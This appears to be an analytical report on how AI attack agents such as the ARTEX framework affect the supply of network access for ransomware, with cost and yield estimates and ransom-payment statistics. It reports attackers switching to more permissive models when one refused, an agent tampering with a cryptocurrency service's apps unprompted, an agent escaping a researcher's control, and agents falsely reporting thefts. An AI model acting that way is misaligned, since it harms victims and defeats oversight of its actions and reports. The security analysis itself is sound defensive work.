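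| Attack begins | Vulnerable firewalls left | If half never get a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes after the patch | almost 10,000 | almost 10,000 |
| 1 day after | 9,672 | 9,836 |
| 14 days after | 6,271 | 8,135 |
| 59 days after | 1,399 | 5,700 |

The slower dates have precedents. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in a widely used gateway, took about two weeks to appear in 2023, and the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, according to Xiao and colleagues.

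An attacker who uses AI to start after one day instead of 14 gets into 54% more firewalls, which is a real gain but far from multiplying the supply. Cutting the delay further, to HexStrike's ten minutes, would add only about 3%. Speed makes a large difference only if the attacker would otherwise be very slow. An attacker who takes one day reaches almost seven times as many firewalls as one who takes 59 days, but only 1.7 times as many if half of the owners never patch.

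Starting early also helps attackers in a way the table leaves out, because a patch closes the flaw but doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who has already created an account. A fast attacker could collect footholds in the first days and sell or use them months later, as The Gentlemen may have done with their stockpile.

Competition between crews reduces the gain further. If five crews have the same exploit after a day, they all find the same 9,672 firewalls. If every crew breaks into all of them and sells the access, 48,360 footholds go on sale, but they lead to no more than 9,672 firewalls. If the first crew into each firewall locks the others out, the crews get an average of 1,934 each. In both cases, AI that makes all five crews faster mostly changes which crew gets in first.

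To enlarge the supply by a lot, AI would have to give criminals more sets of vulnerable devices. Three exploitable flaws that each affected this many devices would provide roughly three times as many footholds as one, less any overlap between the companies affected. New flaws are plentiful, with major organisations publishing about 1,550 of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before April (Epoch AI, 2026). Owners are also taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already exploit (Tenable, 2026), but this mainly helps slow attackers. If the average in the example rose from 30 days to 60, an attacker who waits 14 days would find 7,919 vulnerable firewalls instead of 6,271, while one who waits a day would find only about 2% more.

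The number of new flaws has grown, but the number that attackers exploit within a month has so far stayed near 200. The cheap exploits from the autumn of 2026 came too late to affect that count.

Patching doesn't protect devices with weak passwords. The attacker in Amazon's case could have gotten into the firewalls even if they had been fully up to date. Until owners change the passwords, add a second factor or take the login page off the internet, any criminal with a script can break in, with or without AI.

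## What do the records of criminals' own AI agents show?

After the FortiGate attacker, others also left plans and stolen data on public servers. In the second half of 2026, researchers found the instructions and logs of several people who had used AI agents to attack other people's systems. Many of them used ARTEX, a free program that anyone can connect to a language model. Some of the records show how much the agents stole and how much of it still worked.

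ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to break into a South Korean finance company. The developer denied any involvement and withdrew the code the next day. By then users had made more than 12,000 copies, and modified versions, including a commercial one called ARTEX PRO, still circulate.

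On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The alert said that the tool lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that small groups could now run several campaigns at once.

### What the operator does

The operator connects ARTEX to a language model, names a target and describes the objective in ordinary words. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the framework splits the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents. The agents run existing security tools, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The operator can follow the work on a dashboard and intervene.

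Check Point studied the databases of ten ARTEX installations, and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the operators mostly just asked the agents about progress or occasionally changed their priorities. Model safeguards did little to stop the operators, because they could switch to a more permissive model when one refused a request.

People still decide what to attack and what to do with the results. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous attacks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

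### Counting consoles

The ARTEX dashboard is a web page that many operators leave visible to the whole internet. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a visible dashboard in early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible.

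A month later, researchers had identified 8,427 exposed consoles by their internet addresses, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Withdrawing ARTEX didn't stop it from spreading, but the growth is harder to measure. The December total is about five times Check Point's count of live consoles but only about three times its count of live and former ones, and the two teams may have counted differently.

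None of these figures is a count of criminals. One person can run several consoles, and a server that changes its address may appear twice. Authorised testers run some of the consoles, as Silas Cutler of Censys points out in UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. Even harmful use isn't always criminal. A researcher evaluating ARTEX lost control of an agent, which broke into a sales application at the software company WorkOS. WorkOS now uses ARTEX to test its own systems.

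The evidence of malicious use is stronger for 155 of the 1,465 machines Censys found (10.6%), which also ran at least one other tool that Censys classes as a threat. The true number of attackers could still be higher, because a careful operator would hide the console.

### Certificates, game accounts and cryptocurrency

Check Point could study those ten databases because their owners had misconfigured them. Three of the operations have published results.

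One operator wanted to steal code-signing certificates, which iPhones use to check where an app came from. The operator could potentially resell them. From 14 to 29 October, two ARTEX consoles targeted ten grey-market shops that sign unofficial iPhone apps, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). The agents searched the systems they broke into for certificates, then checked each one's password and expiry date and whether Apple had revoked it. They collected more than 300 certificates, three of which passed every check.

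Another operator gave the agents 13 websites that deal in accounts for Chinese mobile games. Over about five days, the agents found that some servers kept sensitive data in ordinary files that anyone could download. The agents took more than 190,000 sets of credentials for the game Honor of Kings. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, so the full set may have contained roughly 6,000 working logins.

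The third operator wanted cryptocurrency and gave the agents 292 objectives. They worked for four days, exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings, including exposed databases and flaws that let an attacker run commands on a victim's server. The agents earned nothing. Some reported successful thefts because a payment service had returned a "success" response, but the operator's wallet was empty.

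That $0 measures theft, though, and is a poorer guide to access. One agent found cloud credentials that let it alter the iPhone apps a cryptocurrency service distributed. It made a change and confirmed that the attack worked, although nobody had told it to attempt this. A broker might have tried to sell such access, but the operator had no evident plan for it. Someone later restored the original file.

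False reports of success would also be a problem for a broker, whose sales depend on reputation. But a foothold is easier to check than a theft, because the seller can log in again.

### What a usable item costs

Check Point estimated the cost of the certificate operation from the number of tokens the models processed. These tokens are the small units of text by which model companies charge, not session tokens. The operation used about 36 billion, which would cost $700 to $1,500 at the official prices of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. That works out to $2 to $5 per certificate, or $233 to $500 per usable certificate.

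| Operation | What the agents obtained | Usable | Yield | Model cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing certificates | over 300 certificates | 3 | about 1% | $233–500 |
| Game accounts | over 190,000 credentials | about 6,000 | 3.3% | – |
| Cryptocurrency | 230 security findings | no money | 0% | – |

*The 6,000 is an estimate from a sample. A dash means that no cost can be calculated.*

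The cost per usable item depends heavily on what the victims have left exposed. If the game operation had cost $1,500, the upper estimate for the certificates, each working login would still have cost only 25 cents, because of a single badly protected file. The certificate figure rests on only three successes, and a fourth would have lowered the cost per usable item by a quarter.

The certificates were about as likely to work as stolen passwords. Just over 1% of the exposed credentials that Flare tested still worked. The agents did all the checking, which would have been tedious for a person, but they could not make an expired certificate valid.

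Model fees exclude the cost of servers and the operator's time, but some attackers don't pay those fees. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to AI services and using them to pay for the search for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

### Banks and customer records

The South Korean attacks that led to ARTEX's withdrawal exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. The attacks hit three of the country's large banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. CrowdStrike believes the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money.

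The attacker got in through minor systems: a loan enquiry service at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The FBI thinks ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems like these. They can hold valuable customer records, but a ransomware crew would pay much less for access to one unless it also led into the bank's internal network.

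South Korean police have also arrested seven people accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. That averages about 13 organisations per suspect. iAfrica doesn't report how long the attacks took or what the gang did with the records, so the attacks can't be compared with a broker's output.

### ConnectWise

ConnectWise makes software for the outside IT firms that many small companies hire. Its backup service held a single credential that worked in the Microsoft 365 account of every customer who had approved the service. These accounts, called tenants, hold an organisation's email, files and user directory. In October 2026, attackers obtained the credential and used it to sign in to customers' tenants. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX.

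The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* both describe these as attempts, though some press accounts of the FBI's alert say the group gained access to all of them. Huntress, a security firm that monitors smaller companies, confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants, or about 7% of the number tried. It later found successful sign-ins from the attackers' address at more than 300, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

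The attackers used the stolen credential over 2 hours and 21 minutes on 15 October, according to Huntress. That morning, they opened almost as many footholds as Darkweb IQ saw offered privately in an average week of 2025. But they may not have needed AI to do this. The sign-ins followed a fixed order a few seconds apart, which Huntress thinks points to an automated script with a list of targets. ConnectWise hasn't explained how the attackers got the credential, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

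Most of these footholds would also have been hard to sell, because ConnectWise cancelled the credential and so shut off access to every tenant that depended on it, much as happened with the Drift tokens. In one tenant, though, the intruder had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications. That access would have been easier to sell because it would have kept working after ConnectWise's response. Huntress found and removed one of the added credentials.

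### Nine victims or 140?

Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, used one ARTEX installation to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. Press accounts disagree about how many it broke into, giving either nine (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026) or about 140.

CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the intruders installed a backdoor at nine organisations after getting in. The company later told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, this larger figure covers the roughly 70% of targets where CrowdStrike had either confirmed a compromise or found evidence of one with moderate confidence. Nine is probably too low a count of footholds, because criminals can sell access before anyone uses it. But nobody outside CrowdStrike can tell how many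 of the other 131 or so were working footholds.

Whether selling the access would be profitable depends on how many attempts succeeded. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $27 to $58 at the average price per token in the certificate operation. If all 200 attempts cost the same and 140 succeeded, each compromised organisation would have cost $39 to $83 in model fees, far below Darkweb IQ's latest average selling price of $439. If only nine succeeded, each would have cost roughly $600 to $1,300, and a broker selling at the average price would have lost money.

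These cost estimates are very rough, because the 1.4 billion tokens cover only the agents that did the planning, and other attempts may have used far more or far fewer. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Vapor Panda may also have run a model on its own machines, which could have cut the cost substantially.

There is less doubt about the group's speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing can issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike concludes that one operator can probably pursue more targets at once, with a wider range of techniques, than by hand.

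A person still directed the agents at important points, and sometimes supplied the means of entry. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory, with login keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes, where it found details that helped it reach the internal network. AI got new access out of old stolen data in this case, although a skilled intruder could have done the same with more time.

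### Could a broker sell any of this?

None of these accounts describes anyone offering to sell network access obtained with ARTEX. The certificate thief may have meant to resell the certificates, but they give no access to a company's network. The other criminals took data, AI keys or game logins, or tried to steal cryptocurrency. Spies have good reason not to sell a foothold, since a buyer's ransomware attack would alert the victim.

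Still, many of the break-ins produced something a broker could have sold. The three banks, the gang's 90 organisations, Huntress's 162 tenants and Vapor Panda's nine to 140 victims add up to about 264 to 395 organisations. Darkweb IQ and ZeroFox together saw about 2,700 footholds on offer in an average quarter of 2025. If all these break-ins had happened in one quarter and the intruders had sold every foothold, supply would have grown by 10% to 15%. The calculation leaves out unreported attacks, which could be numerous, but it treats a bank's loan enquiry service as equal to a company VPN.

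Passwords and keys that companies publish by mistake may be a more important source of sellable access. Microsoft says that since August, attackers have used ARTEX to search for them on GitHub, where programmers share code. The agents used the ones that worked to enter the companies' cloud systems. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. Scanners already find such secrets, but this system also tests them and uses the access immediately. The attackers then took more keys for themselves, and Help Net Security does not report any sales.

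Records from attackers who used other AI tools suggest the same gap between attempts and useful access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had connected DeepSeek to a framework called Hermes Agent and directed it over Telegram. The agent scanned 460 targets and the attacker breached three organisations, a yield of 0.7%, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). Unit 42 attributes the confirmed breaches to manual exploitation, so the agent saved the attacker more time on searching than on breaking in.

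CloudSEK, a security firm, recovered the working files of another operator who used AI agents. The files listed more than 12,000 administrator accounts that the attacker had created on websites running WordPress, a popular publishing program. This is the closest thing to a bulk supply of footholds in the records, and it is more than Darkweb IQ and ZeroFox saw on offer in all of 2025. But most of these accounts were probably worth little to a ransomware crew, because many WordPress sites belong to individuals, and a company's website often runs on a hosting firm's servers, separate from the company's own network.

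The operator also had a list of 3.4 million machines. If the 12,000 accounts came from that list, the operator got an account on about one machine in 280. Ordinary scripts can attack WordPress sites in bulk too, so the total doesn't show how much the agents added.

As with the FortiGate attacker, almost all of this detail comes from careless people, so the $0 result could understate what a competent criminal would earn. The published cases can also overstate criminals' success, because researchers are more likely to publish an operation with hundreds of stolen certificates than one that found nothing. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 partly address the problem of careless operators, because they are experienced groups and broke into far more organisations, but neither was trying to supply a market.

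In incident response cases since late August, Google has found that extortion crews have started using ARTEX too. As with The Gentlemen's stockpile, any footholds these crews find for their own use would never be listed for sale.

### Forum talk and recorded attacks

Criminals' interest in AI grew well before these campaigns. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, counted 38 forum posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase five months before the release of ARTEX. The posts are evidence of curiosity and perhaps of marketing, since one advertisement can attract many replies, but not of attacks.

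CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, as of its report on Vapor Panda at the end of that month. Wiz, a cloud security firm, also saw rapid growth. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described the increase in successful attacks over the three weeks before 23 November as explosive.

Some of CrowdStrike's increase may come from better detection. CrowdStrike published its first findings on ARTEX on 7 October, and analysts who know a tool's traces will recognise it more often. A near tripling in one month is still better evidence of real adoption than the forum posts. The published totals don't separate crime from espionage, so they can't show how much of the growth could reach the brokers' market.

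## Is ransomware limited by access or by what comes after it?

Some of the footholds that ARTEX users opened would have suited a ransomware crew, but more footholds lead to more ransomware only if crews are short of them. If crews can already get into more networks than they can use, ransomware is limited instead by their labour, victims' willingness to pay or the means of cashing out.

### What each shortage would look like

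A ransomware crew can attack only as many companies as it has both usable footholds and time for. Suppose it has time for ten victims a month. If it has six footholds, four more would allow four more attacks. If it already has 30, another 30 would not allow any more attacks, although the crew could pick richer victims from the longer list.

A ransomware crew's income is the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. Even a crew with plenty of footholds and time will earn little if most victims refuse to pay.

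| | Access is scarce | Labour is scarce | Few victims pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a foothold | High | Low | Low |
| Unsold footholds | Few | Many | Many |
| Attacks, if footholds double | Nearly double | Little change | May rise |
| Total ransoms, if footholds double | Rise with attacks | Little change | Rise less than attacks |

In the last column, ransoms rise less than attacks because crews presumably prefer victims who are likely to pay, so each additional attack brings in less money.

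### Stolen bank passwords and spam

Researchers have found similar bottlenecks in older forms of online crime. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) argued that theft from bank accounts was limited by the supply of money mules, who receive stolen funds and pass them on, rather than by the supply of stolen passwords. A thief with a password can order a transfer, but the bank can usually reverse it once the customer complains. The thief therefore needs a mule to send the money on quickly in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. Mules are hard to recruit, so thieves end up with far more passwords than they can use. This would explain why criminals offered passwords to accounts with large balances for a small fraction of the money in them.

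*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) analysed three months of spam advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites and recorded which banks processed the card payments. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the advertised goods. Spammers could easily replace a blocked website, but few banks would take their business, so pressure on those banks could hurt spammers more than filtering email.

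A foothold, like a stolen bank password, earns nothing until someone turns it into money. But ransomware victims pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment, so a crew can collect a ransom without a money mule or a card-processing bank. The crew still has to launder the money, and Chainalysis, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, credits action against laundering networks with limiting some of the revenue.

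Laundering probably isn't the main limit, though. Ransomware criminals collected $1.1 billion in 2023, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, which relays a Chainalysis report. Unless laundering has become much harder since then, they could have laundered more than they received in 2025. The closest equivalent to the limit set by mules is the victim's decision to pay. Thieves can try to recruit more mules, but ransomware crews can only look for victims under more pressure to pay.

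### More victims, but no more money

In 2025, the number of victims named on leak sites rose by 50%, to nearly 8,000, according to eCrime.ch data supplied to Chainalysis. The ransoms that Chainalysis could trace fell slightly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced ransoms | $892 million | $820 million | –8% |
| Claimed victims | about 5,300 | about 8,000 | +50% |
| Ransom per claimed victim | about $167,000 | about $102,500 | –39% |

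Ransoms didn't rise along with attacks, which looks most like a shortage of paying victims. Corsin Camichel, eCrime.ch's founder, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns". If access had been the only limit, ransoms should have risen too. A fixed supply of labour doesn't fit either, because crews apparently found the time to attack many more companies.

The 8% fall is less certain than it looks, because it compares a revised total for 2024 with a first estimate for 2025. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of about 1%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments. Even at $900 million, the ransom per claimed victim would have fallen by a third.

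The 50% rise in victims is a bigger problem. Groups post false claims and repeat old ones, and the incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several did so in 2025. Leak sites also mostly name victims who haven't paid. A rise in posts could therefore mean that more victims are refusing, according to SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?*

Suppose crews attack 10,000 companies a year and name every company that refuses to pay. If 40% pay, the crews name 6,000 companies. If only 25% pay the following year, they name 7,500, a quarter more from the same number of attacks.

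This effect probably explains only a small part of the rise in 2025. Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, reports that the quarterly share of its clients who paid averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. If those rates applied to all victims, the share who refused would have grown from 70% to 76%, raising the number of names by about 9%. Most of the remaining increase would have to come from more attacks or more false claims.

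Chainalysis's median ransom payment also rose, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes this to gangs focusing on larger victims, but Camichel sees a move towards small and medium-sized companies. The median could rise despite such a move if many victims who would have paid a few thousand dollars stopped paying, because removing the smallest payments raises the median of the rest even if nobody pays more than before.

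### Why payment rates differ

Published payment rates range from 15% to 48%, mostly because they describe different groups of victims.

| Source | Share who paid | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | 28% | Not explained, but apparently based on claimed victims |
| Coveware, early 2026 | 23% | Its own clients |
| Coveware, data theft only, spring 2026 | 15% | Clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted |
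| Sophos, 2026 | 48% | Surveyed victims whose data was encrypted |
| Sophos, recalculated | about 27% | All surveyed victims |

In Sophos's survey, 56% of attacks succeeded in encrypting data. If 48% of those victims paid, about 27% of everyone attacked did, leaving aside the 2% who faced extortion without encryption. That is close to the other firms' figures, but partly by luck, because Sophos includes attacks that the victim stopped before any damage.

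Coveware's payment rate may be too high, because companies with good backups and no intention of paying may never hire a ransom negotiator. But its clients also get professional advice, and Coveware strongly discourages paying for stolen data, so the rate may instead be too low. Coveware also has a commercial reason to understate the rate, since its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and benefits if companies see recovery as the alternative to paying. Coveware says in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that its figures reflect its casework and are not a representative sample.

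The trends are harder to reconcile than the levels. Chainalysis's payment rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. (TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024.) Coveware's average fell by only about six percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and Sophos's rate fell only from 49% to 48% between its last two surveys.

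It is unlikely that more than half of the victims who would have paid in 2024 refused in 2025 when the other two firms noticed so little change. Chainalysis links its low payment rate to more claimed victims and less money paid. If it counted victims named on leak sites, every false claim would have lowered the rate.

Coveware's longer record is better evidence that victims have become less willing to pay. In 2019, 77% of Coveware's clients paid. That fell to 36% in the second quarter of 2024 and 20% in the last quarter of 2025. The rate rose to 23% in early 2026, then dropped to a new low in the second quarter, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*.

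Victims pay least often when criminals only steal data. In the third quarter of 2025, 19% of these victims paid, a record low at the time, and in the second quarter of 2026, 15% did. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) explains that nobody can verify a promise to delete data, and that criminals may return months later to extort the same victim again. Groups that encrypt data account for a disproportionate share of the cases in which victims pay, because encryption interrupts the victim's business. Many of the AI agents in the previous section reached mailboxes and customer records, which are better suited to theft-only extortion, where victims pay least often.

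Ransomware income can rise even when a smaller share of victims pays. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of Coveware's clients paid, and their average payment was $376,941. That is about $87,000 per client, including those who paid nothing. In the first quarter of 2026, the same share paid an average of $680,081, or about $156,000 per client. In the second quarter, the payment rate was at a record low, but the average payment was $1.88 million. Even if only 15% of clients paid, that is about $282,000 per client.

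Most of that jump came from a few very large payments. Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential records from law firms, collected much of the money. The median payment halved to $150,000 in the same quarter. Criminals may therefore have earned more in total in early 2026 even though a typical attack earned less.

### Did crews earn $529 million in three months?

An estimate from Rapid7 seems to contradict the idea that ransom income has stalled. Rapid7 estimates that ransomware groups' revenue was $529.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to ITPro's *Ransomware group profits are rising faster than FTSE 350 firms*. Chainalysis's total for 2025 averages only $205 million a quarter. Rapid7 attributes the growth to access brokers, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026*. If Rapid7 were right about both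 the growth and its cause, that would be strong evidence that access used to limit ransomware.

Neither article explains how Rapid7 calculated the figure, but Rapid7 did explain an earlier estimate. In *The 2024 Ransomware Landscape* (2025), it assumed that 32% of the victims named in 5,939 leak-site posts paid $200,000 each. The payment rate and the amount came from Coveware. The result was $380 million for all of 2024, less than half of what Chainalysis traced. Rapid7 called the calculation rough and said it probably understated the total.

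The new figure, $529.2 million, looks very much like the same calculation for a whole year, which someone may have labelled as quarterly. A 39% increase on $380 million gives $528 million. Under the old formula, $529.2 million would require about 8,270 posts, close to the number of victims claimed in all of 2025. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted only 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026.

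But Rapid7's figures for individual groups don't fit that formula. It credits Qilin with $193 million and The Gentlemen with $52 million between July 2025 and March 2026. To reach $52 million, the old formula would require more than 800 posts from The Gentlemen, but Check Point Research's counts suggest roughly 250. If Rapid7 had instead assumed that every named victim paid $200,000, the total would require 260 posts, which fits much better.

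On the same assumption, $529.2 million would represent 2,646 victims, which is possible for one quarter if Rapid7 counts victims more broadly than Check Point Research does. But the $529.2 million would then be what crews would have earned if every victim had paid.

Either explanation could be wrong, but it is hard to reach $529.2 million in a quarter with realistic assumptions. If 23% of Check Point Research's 2,122 victims had paid Coveware's median payment for that quarter, crews would have collected $147 million. At Coveware's much higher average payment, the total would have been $332 million. Even that could be too high, because Coveware's clients may be larger than the typical company on a leak site.

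Chainalysis misses some payments, and it raised its 2024 total by about 10% the following year. But it would have to have missed about 60% of the money for an average quarter of 2025 to match Rapid7's figure. Rapid7's estimate is therefore weak evidence that revenue rose by 39%, and even weaker evidence that brokers caused the rise.

### What prices and profit shares suggest

Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, and ransom payments were nearly 58 times that traced income. Chainalysis takes this ratio as a sign that buying access brings a high return. If crews had been competing for scarce footholds, they should have bid up prices until brokers received much more of that return.

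The ratio exaggerates the gap, because crews often break in without a broker. If attacks that used handed-over access produced 30% of the ransoms, the same as their share of ransomware-related incidents in Mandiant's data, brokers received about 6% of the money from those attacks. That is still small, though it omits any cut of the profits paid to brokers that Chainalysis hasn't traced.

Low prices could also mean that most footholds are useless. The ransom per claimed victim in 2025, $102,500, would buy about 150 footholds at Chapman's average price of $671. If a crew had to try 150 footholds to find one that led to a successful attack, good access would be scarce even though an average foothold was cheap. Darkweb IQ describes the market as full of cheap access that is hard to use, which is consistent with this.

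Nobody publishes the number of footholds that go unsold, but Darkweb IQ and ZeroFox together saw about 10,800 offers in 2025. If 30% of the attacks on the nearly 8,000 claimed victims used access handed over by someone else, that would be about 2,400 attacks, or one for every four or five offers. Many footholds were probably never used or were sold to buyers with other purposes, although some led to attacks on companies that paid before they were publicly named and so aren't in the count.

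Affiliates receive far more than brokers. The ransomware group The Gentlemen lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, one of the highest shares on the market, to attract experienced operators from other groups, according to Halcyon's *Threat Assessment The Gentlemen*. This suggests that groups compete hard for people who can carry out attacks. Affiliates' income isn't directly comparable with brokers', though, because affiliates often find their own access and pay their own costs. Some crews also offer 20–50% of the profits for access, which suggests that some kinds of foothold aren't easy to find.

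### The work after the break-in

In the second quarter of 2026, intruders moved between machines in 76% of Coveware's cases and also stole data in 76%. They used remote-control tools in 69% and mapped the network or searched for files in 52%. Coveware describes most of this work as manual. The ransomware group DragonForce runs a service that searches stolen data collections of more than 300 gigabytes for the most damaging information.

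A few experienced people can account for much of a group's output. Check Point Research describes Devman, a group whose operator had worked with the ransomware groups Conti and Black Basta. Interpol added him to its wanted list in January 2026, and the group's sites were offline by early February. Its claimed victims fell from 82 in the last quarter of 2025 to 25 in the first quarter of 2026, and 24 of those 25 appeared in January. A lack of footholds probably doesn't explain such a sudden stop.

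The work can require a lot of organisation. Tens of thousands of internal messages from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups, were leaked in February 2022. They showed that it had salaried programmers, testers and negotiators, and that its managers struggled to keep low-level staff. IBM's article, published after the record year of 2023, also lists a shortage of talent among the leading groups' problems.

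About 200,000 Black Basta messages from the year to September 2024 leaked in February 2025. Members looked up companies' revenues, worked through stolen logins and discussed buying exploits, so they spent time and money on getting access as well as on using it. In May 2025, another leak exposed LockBit's affiliate panel, with more than 4,400 negotiation messages from the previous five months.

The most useful number would be the share of a crew's footholds that ended in a payment. Negotiation messages can't show it, because a negotiation begins only after a crew has attacked and the victim has made contact. An affiliate who tried 20 purchased logins and gave up on 19 would appear in them only once. Internal chats may mention some of the failures, but nobody had reason to record each one.

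The limit that labour sets on attacks can rise, however. ZeroFox counted an average of about 573 victims a month in 2025 and 718 a month from January to October 2026, an increase of 25%, according to Help Net Security. ZeroFox expects new groups to drive further growth in 2027. New groups add labour if they can find competent affiliates.

### The Gentlemen's stockpile

The ransomware group The Gentlemen is the best case for the view that access limits ransomware. Its founder was a Qilin affiliate who left after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. According to Check Point Research, the group had about 14,700 FortiGate firewalls that it had already exploited and 969 VPN logins that it had guessed and checked. It named 38 victims within weeks of starting.

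The claim that the stockpile caused the rapid growth is an inference, but the victims' locations support it. Only 13.3% of the group's victims were in the United States, compared with 49.6% of all ransomware victims, while 10.8% were in Thailand. Check Point Research thinks the group attacked where it already had access, although it may also have avoided American victims to attract less attention from the police.

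The size of the stockpile, however, suggests that the group was limited by what comes after access. The stockpile held more potential ways in than the 10,800 footholds that Darkweb IQ and ZeroFox saw on offer in all of 2025, yet the group claimed only 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, attacking one company per firewall would take 22 years. Many of the firewalls probably led to worthless networks, belonged to the same companies or stopped being accessible. But even if only one in ten was usable, the group would have had enough for more than two years.

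The group's later growth also suggests that something besides access limited it at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* reports 300 incidents from March to May 2026. By 2 November, ZeroFox had recorded 935 for the year. If the counts from different firms are comparable, the group went from about 55 victims a month in the first quarter to about 110 a month afterwards. Unless the group found much more access, it most likely grew because the 90% share attracted more affiliates.

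The stockpile may thus have given the group a fast start and determined whom it attacked, while the number of affiliates determined how quickly it could attack them.

### Bursts of access and broker income

Mass exploitation provides more direct evidence that access limits ransomware. Cl0p, a group that mostly steals data without encrypting it, attacked about 390 organisations through a flaw in Cleo's file-transfer software and listed them on its leak site in the first quarter of 2025. They made up about 17% of the victims Check Point Research counted that quarter. When this established group gained access to hundreds of companies at once, it had enough labour to steal from them.

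Akira, a ransomware group that encrypts data, did something similar. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) attributes the group's record number of attacks in July and August 2025 to a single vulnerability. Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases that quarter, but its share had fallen to 12% by early 2026 and 8% in the following quarter. We would expect this decline if the easy access had run out, though other groups' growth would also have reduced Akira's share.

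But more attacks did not bring in proportionately more money. Akira's victims paid more often than average but usually paid small amounts, and the average ransom among Coveware's clients fell by 66% in the quarter when Akira made its record number of attacks. Check Point Research says that mass data theft, Cl0p's speciality, is bringing diminishing returns. A sudden increase in access can apparently produce a burst of victims, but the crew's income depends on who those victims are and what it can threaten them with.

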